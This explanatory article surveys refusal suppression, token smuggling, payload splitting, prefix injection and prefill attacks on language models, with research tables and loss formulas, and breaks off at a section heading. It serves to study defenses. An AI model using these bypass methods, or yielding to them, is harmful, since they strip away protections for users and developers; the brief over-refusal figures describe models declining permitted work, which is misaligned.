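# Refusal suppression and token-level smuggling: how they bypass safety training in language models

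## How models learn to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

Refusal suppression and token-level smuggling are two families of techniques for getting a language model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. In refusal suppression, the user adds instructions that rule out the words and phrasings the model normally uses to decline. In token-level smuggling, the user encodes the request, splits it up or changes how it divides into tokens, so that the model can still interpret it but no longer treats it as something to refuse. Both are forms of jailbreaking, and both drew attention in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers study them to make deployed models safer, and because the success of such simple attacks is evidence about what safety training does and doesn't change in a model.

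### Tokens and replies

A language model operates on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or a piece of one, which a separate program called the tokenizer produces from text. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Applying the same merges in the same order to new text divides it in one way, called the canonical tokenization. A common word such as "garden" usually becomes one token, and a rare one such as "gardenesque" becomes several. Text in a cipher contains few of the letter sequences that were merged, so it splits into many short tokens. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses this pattern to detect disguised prompts. The model receives only the tokens' index numbers, so any ability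 it has with spelling comes indirectly from its training data.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of a reply, the probability of the whole reply is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

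Each factor depends on every token before it, including those the model has just produced, so the first word of a reply can greatly change the chance of a refusal. In a made-up example, a model opens its reply to a certain request with "Sorry" 90% of the time and with "Sure" the other 10%. It goes on to refuse in 99% of the replies that open with "Sorry" but in only 2% of those that open with "Sure", so it refuses 89% of the time overall (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.02). Swapping only the two opening probabilities lowers that to 12%.

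A chat is also a single sequence of this kind. It usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Control tokens, which users normally never see, mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The formula has no term for who wrote a token, so if somebody else writes the first words of the reply, the model computes the probability of the next token just as it would if it had written those words itself.

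### Teaching a model to refuse

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, and a plausible continuation of a harmful question is often an answer. The model learns to refuse in later training. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes the usual sequence as supervised fine-tuning, often followed by either reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization.

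In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and the replies they want, including harmful requests paired with refusals. Training raises the probability of each token in the example reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. The language model then writes replies of its own, and training adjusts it to maximise

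$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical, so the penalty keeps the model near its starting point. RLHF scores each reply as a whole and rewards high scores. Refusals score well where annotators preferred them over harmful answers. Some developers get part of the feedback from another model.

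*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to learn from the same comparisons without reinforcement learning. The trick, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out step by step, is that the RLHF objective has a known optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. A comparison between two replies to one prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. That leaves a loss that developers can compute from the language model alone:

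$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

with $y_w$ the preferred reply, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Direct preference optimization rewards making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the frozen copy. For a harmful request the preferred reply is a refusal. Developers need harmless requests in the data too, with the roles reversed, or the model may learn to refuse far too much.

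These methods all train the model's responses to prompts in the training data. How far the behaviour extends to other prompts has to be tested, and *Direct Preference Optimization* lists generalization beyond the training distribution among its open questions.

Many services also use filters, separate from the model, to check incoming prompts and outgoing replies. The model may still refuse a prompt that gets past the filter.

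### What counts as a jailbreak

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define restricted behaviours as those that a developer has trained a model to avoid. In a jailbreak attack, someone who wants an answer to a prompt P that asks for such behaviour sends the model an altered version, P′, and the attack succeeds only if the reply addresses what P asked for. If a model misreads a scrambled request and answers some other question, it has not refused, but the attack has still failed because the response is off-topic. Wei and colleagues labelled such outcomes "unclear". They did not grade on-topic replies for accuracy or quality.

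Wei and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send text through a chat interface. The attacker cannot see the weights or training data, or change the system prompt or message history, but can read a refusal and try again with a different prompt P′. Wei and colleagues marked one of their own tests as outside this threat model because it placed the attack in the system prompt. Refusal suppression and most token-level smuggling need only the access an ordinary chat user has.

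Other attackers have more access than a chat user. Some programming interfaces, and any copy of a model that people run on their own hardware, allow prefilling, in which the caller writes the first tokens of the reply and the model continues from them. In prefix injection, which needs only a text prompt, the user asks the model to begin with certain words, and the model may decline. Someone who runs the model directly can also bypass the tokenizer and feed in a token sequence that the tokenizer would never produce. An attacker with access to training can change the weights. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) examines attackers who fine-tune a model on data that contain jailbreak prompts. They sometimes do this through a provider's own fine-tuning service, where moderation blocked some of the attempts on Claude. Experiments with prefilled replies or altered weights can reveal a good deal about how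 a model refuses, but they don't show that a chat user could get the same result.

### Two ways safety training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two failure modes, both of which can be illustrated with a harmless example. Suppose a publisher has trained its assistant for reading clubs never to reveal how a detective novel ends.

Competing objectives is a failure that occurs when following instructions or continuing text fluently conflicts with refusing. Developers train a chat model to do all three, and on most prompts the three agree. Suppose a reader asks the assistant who the murderer is and adds that the reply may contain no apology and no "unfortunately". Training has penalised the model for ignoring harmless instructions like this one. Following it lowers the probability of the tokens that would open a refusal, so other openings become more likely. Once the reply has begun like an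 answer, pretraining makes the model more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. Wei and colleagues explain refusal suppression this way. The conflicting instruction doesn't have to mention refusing. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a demand for a single-letter answer was enough to make a refusal much less likely.

Wei and colleagues trace this failure to the training objective. OpenAI's objective for InstructGPT, on which they say GPT-4 is based, includes the KL penalty and a term for predicting pretraining text well, so even safety training balances refusals against the model's earlier behavior. The formula makes this tradeoff clear. It is less clear that the tradeoff explains any particular jailbreak, because a penalty on overall drift does not determine which prompts the model will fail to refuse.

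Pretraining data are larger and far more varied than safety data, so a model learns to handle kinds of input for which its safety training included no refusals. This gap is called mismatched generalization. For example, the same reader might send the question about the murderer in Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as plain letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model can decode Base64 because it was in the pretraining data, but the publisher's examples of declining were all in ordinary English. The assistant therefore names the murderer, even without any instruction about how to reply. Splitting the question into fragments or respelling it is the same kind of smuggling.

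If these diagnoses are right, the two failures need different repairs. Adding encoded requests to the safety data should narrow a gap in coverage, but it would do little against a prompt that makes its request in plain English and restricts how the model can reply. Wei and colleagues also argue that scale alone won't fix either failure. Competing objectives probably stem from what training optimises, not from the size of the model or its dataset, and mismatched generalization may get worse with scale because larger models gain new abilities that safety training must then cover. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 from outside and could not inspect how either company had trained its model. *Jailbreak-Tuning* still sorts attacks by these two failures, and Giarrusso and colleagues match refusal suppression to competing objectives and encoding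 to mismatched generalization.

### Where the names come from

The earliest work on smuggling targeted filters as well as the model's own training. In *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) set out to beat OpenAI's input filter, its output filter and the model's trained tendency to give useless replies to malicious prompts. They argued that instruction-following models have some of the abilities of an ordinary computer program, such as storing a string in a variable, joining strings and carrying out steps in order. They took the term "payload splitting" from computer security, where an attacker breaks malicious code into pieces that don't set off a detector individually. In a harmless demonstration, they put "Write a Twitter thread" in one variable and "on inflation" in another, then asked ChatGPT to join the two and answer the result, which it did. They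 treated obfuscation, by which they mainly meant typos and synonyms, as a different attack.

The term "token smuggling" comes from a 2023 Reddit post by a user called Nin_kat. The post's title promised a jailbreak that would "smuggle illegal tokens to the backend". That March, the news site Pirate Wires (2023) explained the phrase as breaking up tokens that GPT-4 does not piece together until it has started its output. Wei and colleagues used it as another name for payload splitting, but they meant cutting sensitive words into substrings, while Kang and colleagues had mostly divided whole sentences. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a report on a competition in which more than 2,800 people tried to override models' instructions, also equates token smuggling with payload splitting. But *Obfuscation/Token Smuggling*, an article by Schulhoff on the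 teaching site Learn Prompting, calls token smuggling "roughly the same as obfuscation" and covers it together with Base64 and fill-in-the-blank puzzles.

Later taxonomies still classify these techniques differently. Giarrusso and colleagues use the category "cognitive overload" for fragments that the model must recombine, and "encoding and obfuscation" for words broken up with punctuation. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, treat payload splitting, reversible encoding and changes inside individual words as three separate families. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection (the overriding of an application's instructions by other text), puts all three under obfuscation. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), payload splitting means cutting sensitive words into syllables and storing them in variables. Two papers that report success rates for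 "payload splitting" may therefore have tested different techniques.

Wei and colleagues introduced the term "refusal suppression" for instructions that rule out common forms of refusal. Giarrusso and colleagues use it more broadly, for any explicit instruction to comply and not refuse. Interpretability researchers sometimes use the same term for editing a model's internal activations so that it stops refusing, a different technique that requires access to the model's weights.

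From here on, refusal suppression means only prompt instructions that forbid the words and forms of a refusal. Token-level smuggling covers encoding, splitting or re-segmenting a request so that it does not trigger the refusals learned in safety training. Payload splitting is the type of smuggling in which the model has to join harmless-looking fragments.

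## Instructions that forbid a refusal

The refusal suppression prompt that Wei and colleagues tested surrounded a plainly worded request with a list of rules. The rules forbade apologies, notes, disclaimers, a set of words common in refusals, and negative remarks about the subject of the request. Each rule could be an ordinary style instruction, but together they exclude most of the sentences that chat models used to refuse requests in 2023.

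### How the rules change the reply

A model that follows these rules assigns less probability to its usual refusal openings. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, the lost probability shifts to other openings.

An invented example shows how large the shift can be. Suppose a reader asks the reading-club assistant who the murderer is. Before any rules, openings that lead to a refusal hold 0.97 of the probability and openings that lead to an answer hold 0.03. The model computes these probabilities from scores called logits: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Subtracting 5 from a token's logit therefore multiplies its weight by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067. If the rules take 5 off the logit of every refusal opening and leave the other logits alone, then

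$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.97\,e^{-5}} \approx 0.82$$

Openings that begin an answer have the same scores as before, and they become the most likely choice only because the scores of refusal openings have fallen. Once the model has begun an answer, it keeps answering because that is the fluent way to continue the text.

The same cut has much less effect when the model is more likely to refuse. If the refusal openings had started at a probability of 0.9999, the probability of answering would have risen to only about 0.015. The same list of rules can therefore work on some requests and fail on others in the same model. The effect also depends on how the software picks tokens. At temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, a cut that leaves a refusal opening most probable has no visible effect, but a slightly larger cut can change the entire reply.

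Real rules also leave more gaps than the example does, because they ban particular words and a model has other ways to decline. Wei and colleagues describe a case in which they gave GPT-4 the full list of rules and asked for its favourite adult websites. The reply began "Being an AI language model" and politely declined without using any of the banned words.

### The 2023 experiment and its controls

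In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their main set had 32 harmful requests. Half were the full set of harmful examples that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 in its technical report, and they adapted the other half from Anthropic's records of people trying to make its models misbehave. These requests were hard targets because the developers had used such examples to inform their safety training. Wei and colleagues sampled replies at temperature 0 and labelled each by hand as a refusal, a harmful reply on the topic, or unclear.

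They also had GPT-4 write a larger set, kept the 317 requests that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 declined when asked plainly, and did not look at these requests until after collecting the data. They tested only the three most successful attacks on this set. The figures for refusal suppression and prefix injection come from only the 32 requests, so each request accounts for about three percentage points.

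| Share of the 32 requests that got a harmful, on-topic reply | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| The same rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules about style only | 22% | 25% | 69% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| "Hello!" as the prefix | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Refusal suppression succeeded on eight requests with GPT-4 and five with Claude. Alone, these results would be weak evidence for the explanation, because a list of rules also makes the prompt longer, gives it an unusual layout and puts mentions of apologies and disclaimers next to the request. Any of these changes might have led the models to comply.

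The inverted list addresses that concern. It kept the format and much of the vocabulary but reversed the advice, for instance by telling the model to consider apologising. The attack's success rate fell to zero on all three models. If the direction of the rules made no difference, the chance that all eight of the GPT-4 outcomes that differed between the lists would favour the same list is under 1%. For Claude's five, the chance is about 6%, so the evidence is weaker. All three models also answered a harmless control question correctly under both lists, so the rules had not simply confused them.

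However, the inverted list invites a refusal, which could have cancelled an effect that any list of rules would have had. The closest thing to a neutral list in the experiment was the style list, which had the same layout but covered matters such as punctuation and word length. It never mentioned refusing, yet it did about as well as refusal suppression on GPT-4 and better on the other two models. Wei and colleagues explain this by saying that these models had learned to refuse in a polished, professional register, which such rules make unlikely. If so, any rule that a model's usual refusal would break might be enough to prevent it.

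Prefix injection instead asks for a cheerful opening that a refusal would be unlikely to follow. The version with "Hello!" tests whether the content of the opening matters, since a greeting can precede a refusal as easily as an answer. On GPT-4, this version reduced successes from seven to two, as expected, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The comparison is uninformative on Claude because prefix injection never worked there. In the one failed attempt on Claude that the paper shows, the reply opened with an apology instead of the requested words, so the injected opening could not influence what followed.

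### Combining attacks

Wei and colleagues also combined several simple methods in a single prompt. Their three combinations succeeded on 56%, 69% and 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4, and on 66%, 84% and 81% with Claude. Each rate was at least twice that of refusal suppression alone. On the held-out requests, the two strongest combinations succeeded on 93% and 86% with GPT-4, and on 87% and 89% with Claude, so their success was not merely a result of tuning to the smaller set.

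Adding more methods did not always help, and Claude's rate dropped slightly from 84% to 81%. The combinations almost never succeeded with GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not interpret such complicated prompts, not because it had become better at refusing. Nearly all of its replies were unclear, and it also failed the harmless control question.

These numbers measure how exposed the models were, but they are little help in explaining why. The combinations mixed methods based on competing objectives with methods based on mismatched generalization, and the numbers do not separate the two contributions.

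Three years later, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, reported a similar jump on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained to reason explicitly about safety before replying. They wrote ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm and combined up to three elements, none of which was a ban on refusing. Success rose from 14.3% with one element to 71.4% with all three.

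The percentages equal one seventh and five sevenths, and the table that reports them counts the categories in which an attack succeeded. The rise therefore seems to be from one category to five, although the text defines the rate as a share of replies. The table gives a result for only one of the three elements on its own, and the best pair did as well as all three together. Shida and colleagues argue that several demands at once take up capacity the model would otherwise use to judge safety. They didn't measure that capacity, and if they were right, a third demand might have raised the rate further. They conclude more modestly that safety training had covered the elements one by one but not in combination, which they class as mismatched generalization. The study doesn't test refusal suppression, but it shows that combinations were still a problem for at least one model in 2026.

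### Suppression as a term in a loss

Someone with access to a model's weights can search directly for text that makes refusals unlikely, whereas a chat user has to rely on the model to follow instructions. The best-known search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing.

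Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, gave the search a second aim, which was to make refusals less likely. A revised version by Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025) appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their reasoning is that refusals are much alike, whereas harmful answers differ from one request to the next, so refusals are the narrower target. The search minimises

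$$L = L_{\text{affirm}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{refuse}}$$

where $L_{\text{affirm}}$ is low when the model is likely to open by agreeing, $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is low when stock refusal phrases are unlikely anywhere in the reply, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

For the second term, Zhou and colleagues used the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of a refusal token. This loss is about 2.3 when $q$ is 0.9 and about 0.01 when $q$ is 0.01, so lowering $q$ further barely reduces the loss once a refusal is unlikely. Training normally raises a token's probability by minimising $-\log q$. Flipping the sign would lower the probability instead, but $\log q$ falls without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so the search would keep reducing already tiny refusal probabilities at the expense of everything else.

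They also gave the early tokens of the affirmative opening more weight than the later ones. GCG averages its loss over the whole target sentence, so the loss can be low while the first token is still "Sorry". In a pilot run, the string with the lowest GCG loss was not the one that succeeded most often.

Many studies count a reply as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase. This test can overstate the success of this attack because the search deliberately removes those phrases. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that keyword matching gave attacks in low-resource languages an average success rate of 96.0%, while a language model applying a scoring rubric gave 2.7%. To avoid relying on keyword matching alone, Zhou and colleagues also used the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful replies. By that measure, their attack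 had a higher success rate than GCG on all five additional open models they tested with AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The gains ranged from 3 percentage points on Llama-3-8B (59% to 62%) to 21 on Llama-3.1-8B (40% to 61%).

Some of that gain may come from something other than suppressing refusals. They also varied $\alpha$ on another set of requests, including a setting of zero, which keeps the new weighting but drops the refusal term. They report that the attack beat GCG at every setting, so the weighting probably accounts for some of the gain.

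The strings also transferred poorly to other models. Those found on open models worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with average success rates of 50% to 60%, but only when the conversation had no system prompt. Adding the default system prompt cut the success rate to zero. None of the strings worked on the GPT-4, Claude or Gemini models that Zhou and colleagues tried.

These experiments are useful for the explanation of refusal suppression because they act directly on probabilities. In open models, a search that makes refusal phrases less likely tends to produce more harmful answers, as the toy calculation suggests. The experiments do not show whether a model suppresses its own refusals because it is following instructions, since an optimised string contains no instruction.

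### Newer models

Among recent studies, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) comes closest to rerunning the 2023 tests. Luo and Han used the refusal suppression and prefix injection prompts from Wei and colleagues' paper and sent each of 100 harmful requests five times. They counted a success if the HarmBench classifier judged any of the five replies harmful. The baseline was the plain request, also sent five times. They switched off reasoning in models that had it.

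Refusal suppression still worked well on older models. It raised the success rate from 46% to 92% on GPT-3.5, from 16% to 46% on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, and from 7% to 38% on GPT-4o. It made almost no difference on Claude Sonnet 4 (8% against 5%). Prefix injection had lost more of its effect. It did no better than the plain request on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, and did worse on Llama 3.1.

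The rise from 25% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 38% for GPT-4o doesn't show a decline in safety, because the newer figure allows five attempts at temperature 1. If every request had the same chance of succeeding at each attempt, a 9% chance per attempt would produce the 38%.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were well behind the best models by the time of this study. Luo and Han left out the most advanced closed models partly because their attacks almost never worked on them in pilot runs. Franco (2026) tested newer Anthropic models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* and found similarly low success rates for other fixed prompts. Six ready-made disguises, which did not include refusal suppression, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. When a second model kept rewriting the prompt in response to the target's replies, the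 success rate rose to 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5.

*SHAPE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal suppression on a harmless task, with less reassuring results. It set up language models as linear algebra tutors whose system prompt told them to withhold the answer from students who had not yet mastered the necessary concepts. It then added a refusal suppression prompt to the student's question and measured how often the tutor still withheld the answer.

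| Share of cases in which the tutor withheld the answer | No attack | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 82% |
| Qwen3-80B | 99% | 0% |

The larger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, complied far more often than smaller models from the same families. Haiku's resistance was partly over-refusal, since even without an attack it supplied the answer in only 39% of the cases where the student had earned it. The effect also depended on the wording of the instruction. Opus 4.5 withheld the answer 90% of the time when asked for an affirmative opening, but only 6% of the time under restrictions such as a ban on clarifying questions or a limit on length.

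Two features of the design limit what these results show about safety training. First, the refusal suppression prompt also told the tutor to disregard all earlier instructions, which is an attack in its own right. Second, the tutors withheld solutions because the system prompt told them to, not because they had been trained to treat a solved exercise as harmful. Zhao and colleagues attribute the attack's success to this difference. They observed a conflict between two instructions, and a model that readily abandons an instruction in its system prompt may still refuse requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

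### How far the controls support the explanation

The 2023 controls strongly suggest that what the rules ask for affects whether the model refuses. It's less clear that competing objectives is the best explanation. Safety data may contain few refusals written under unusual restrictions, in which case a model that must avoid its usual phrases has never learned another way to refuse. That would be a gap in coverage, and so a case of mismatched generalization. The success of the style rules is consistent with both explanations, and the inverted list can't distinguish between them because it lets the model refuse in its usual words.

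Training could help to separate the two explanations. A developer could add examples of refusals that follow the imposed rules, then test the model on unfamiliar kinds of rules. Lasting resistance would suggest a coverage problem, while continued success with new rules would favour a conflict built into the training objective. The 2023 results hint at how such training might turn out. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and three of the four role-play prompts they took from a jailbreak-sharing site never worked on Claude v1.3. So targeted training could defeat particular attacks that exploit competing objectives. However, under two of those prompts Claude refused even the harmless control question, and the model remained vulnerable to other methods.

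Wei and colleagues had only outside access to GPT-4, so they could not check whether their rules lowered the probability of refusal openings. The low success rates on newer closed models are ambiguous for the same reason. Developers may have made refusals more robust in general, trained on this prompt, which has been public since 2023, or added a filter that intercepts it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a model whose token probabilities they can read with and without the rules.

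## Why the first few tokens decide whether a model refuses

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and read the probability of every possible next token. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to compare the base versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, which have only had pretraining, with the chat versions, which have also had safety training. They found that the two versions of each model differ mainly in the first few tokens of their replies to harmful requests, and called this shallow safety alignment. A deeply aligned model, in their terms, could still refuse after its reply had started badly.

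Qi and colleagues did not test refusal suppression, but their finding would explain why a method as crude as banning a handful of phrases can work. Such a ban could undo safety training if it applies to the few tokens where that training has most of its effect.

### Stock openings

The main test set, HEx-PHI, contains 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful. The chat models refused in very uniform language. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

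Qi and colleagues then gave the base models a similar start by writing a refusal phrase as the first words of the reply and letting the model continue.

| Share of the base model's replies that GPT-4 judged harmful | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No opening supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

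When their responses began with the longest phrase, models without safety training did about as well as the chat models, which scored 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied. Base models can do this because they were trained on a lot of ordinary text, where people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what was asked. "I apologize" alone is a weaker sign of refusal, since people also write it before a late answer.

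Safety training can therefore produce a nearly perfect score on a test like this one by making a refusal phrase likely at the start of a reply, without changing anything else about the model. The experiment doesn't show that this happened in the chat models. To find out, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models further into a reply.

### Comparing the models token by token

They needed harmful answers for this comparison, and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write one for each of the 330 instructions. They then fed every answer $y$ to both versions of a model and computed, at each position $k$, how far apart their predictions of the next token were:

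$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

This is the KL divergence of the chat model from the base model. The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, $x$ is the instruction, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$.

In an invented case with only two possible tokens, if the chat model assigns the refusal token a probability of 0.9 and the base model assigns it 0.05, the divergence is about 2.4. If they assign it 0.52 and 0.50, the divergence is under 0.001.

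For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once the answer already contained several harmful tokens, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model would. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5.

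However, the curve reflects all the differences between a chat model and its base model, not only those from safety training. Developers also train chat models to follow instructions and to write in a certain style. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, repeated the measurement on six models with both harmful and harmless prompts and found that the divergence was highest at the start for both. Chat training in general therefore seems to change the opening of a reply more than the rest.

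Some of the decline would appear regardless of training. Text becomes easier to predict as it goes on, and two models that are both confident in the same next word can't diverge much. Low divergence late in a harmful answer therefore doesn't show whether the chat model has any resistance left at that point. A more direct test is to start a reply with harmful text and see what the model does next.

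### Writing the opening for the model

Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first tokens of each harmful answer and let the model continue. Without prefilled tokens, it almost never produced harmful text.

| Harmful tokens prefilled | Share of replies judged harmful |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

The first five harmful tokens, only a few words, caused most of the increase in harmful output, and going from 20 to 40 added almost nothing. Even after 40 harmful tokens, this rather old and small model still avoided harmful output in more than 40% of cases. Most of its protection, but not all of it, was therefore "a few tokens deep".

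The first few tokens matter so much because the probability of a reply is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose training reduced the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and changed nothing else. The probability of the whole answer would also be zero, and the model would pass any test in which it writes its own replies. But anyone who supplied the first token would get the rest of the answer as if the model had no safety training.

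Qi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to attacks that don't write into the reply. GCG, the gradient-based search for adversarial text, usually optimizes only for an agreeable opening, which would be a poor target if the model refused later in the reply. Sampling with many different settings also produced harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat for 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions. Repetition alone may explain a good part of that. If a model begins with a refusal 99% of the time and someone samples 50 replies, the chance that at least one begins differently is about 40%.

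A person using a chat window can't write the opening of the model's reply and has to get the model to produce it. This is harder, as a comparison by Guo and colleagues illustrates. They ran the 2023 refusal suppression prompt on six open models and measured the share of replies that a judge model rated safe. Depending on the model, the share fell by 4 to 17 percentage points on AdvBench and by 13 to 58 points on Sorry-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions in 44 finer categories.

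Before the attack, the same models had given safe replies to at least 94% of the AdvBench requests but to as few as 54% of the Sorry-Bench requests. This fits the earlier toy calculation, in which the same cut had less effect when the model was more likely to refuse. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two benchmarks also used different judges.

### Who can still prefill

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can prefill it. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six developers with 23 kinds of opening. The requests came from ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful only if two judge models both rated the reply as seriously helpful to the attacker,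 a stricter standard than the absence of a refusal.

Every model was vulnerable. For five of the six large, recent models examined most closely, close to 100% of the requests succeeded with at least one opening. For the sixth, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, 75% did. These figures allow the attacker 115 attempts per request (five versions of each of the 23 openings), so they are weak evidence of how often a single attempt works. With five attempts using only the most successful kind of opening, the success rate was still 74% for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for four of the others.

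Part of this success came from repeated attempts rather than prefilling. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful reply to 83% of the requests when Struppek and colleagues repeated them 115 times without prefilling. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the models that refused plain requests most reliably, but its rate of harmful replies also rose above 90% with the most effective type of opening. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family. Some large reasoning models resisted generic openings better than other models, but openings tailored to each model raised the success rate again.

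These results show that a weakness Qi and colleagues found in 7-billion-parameter models in 2024 was still present in much more capable models two years later, but they don't show that the cause is the same. One type of explanation is that safety training changes a model's output without fully changing its internal representations. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) regard such explanations as unsettled hypotheses about particular models and interventions.

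Whether users can prefill a closed model's replies depends on the provider, and Anthropic has changed its policy. In 2024 Qi and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's programming interface let callers prefill Claude's replies. In 2025 Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* still recommended prefilling for harmless uses such as enforcing an output format. Prefilling did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before replying.

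Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support prefilling, even when customers reach them through Amazon's or Google's cloud, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's notice to its customers. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that prefilling returns an error, and its *Migration guide* for Fable 5.1 keeps the restriction. Both guides advise developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead.

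Blocking prefilling at the interface stops ordinary customers from using the attack but leaves the model unchanged. It also prevents outside researchers from repeating the experiment on these models, so public evidence about shallow safety alignment comes largely from open models.

### Removing refusals by retraining

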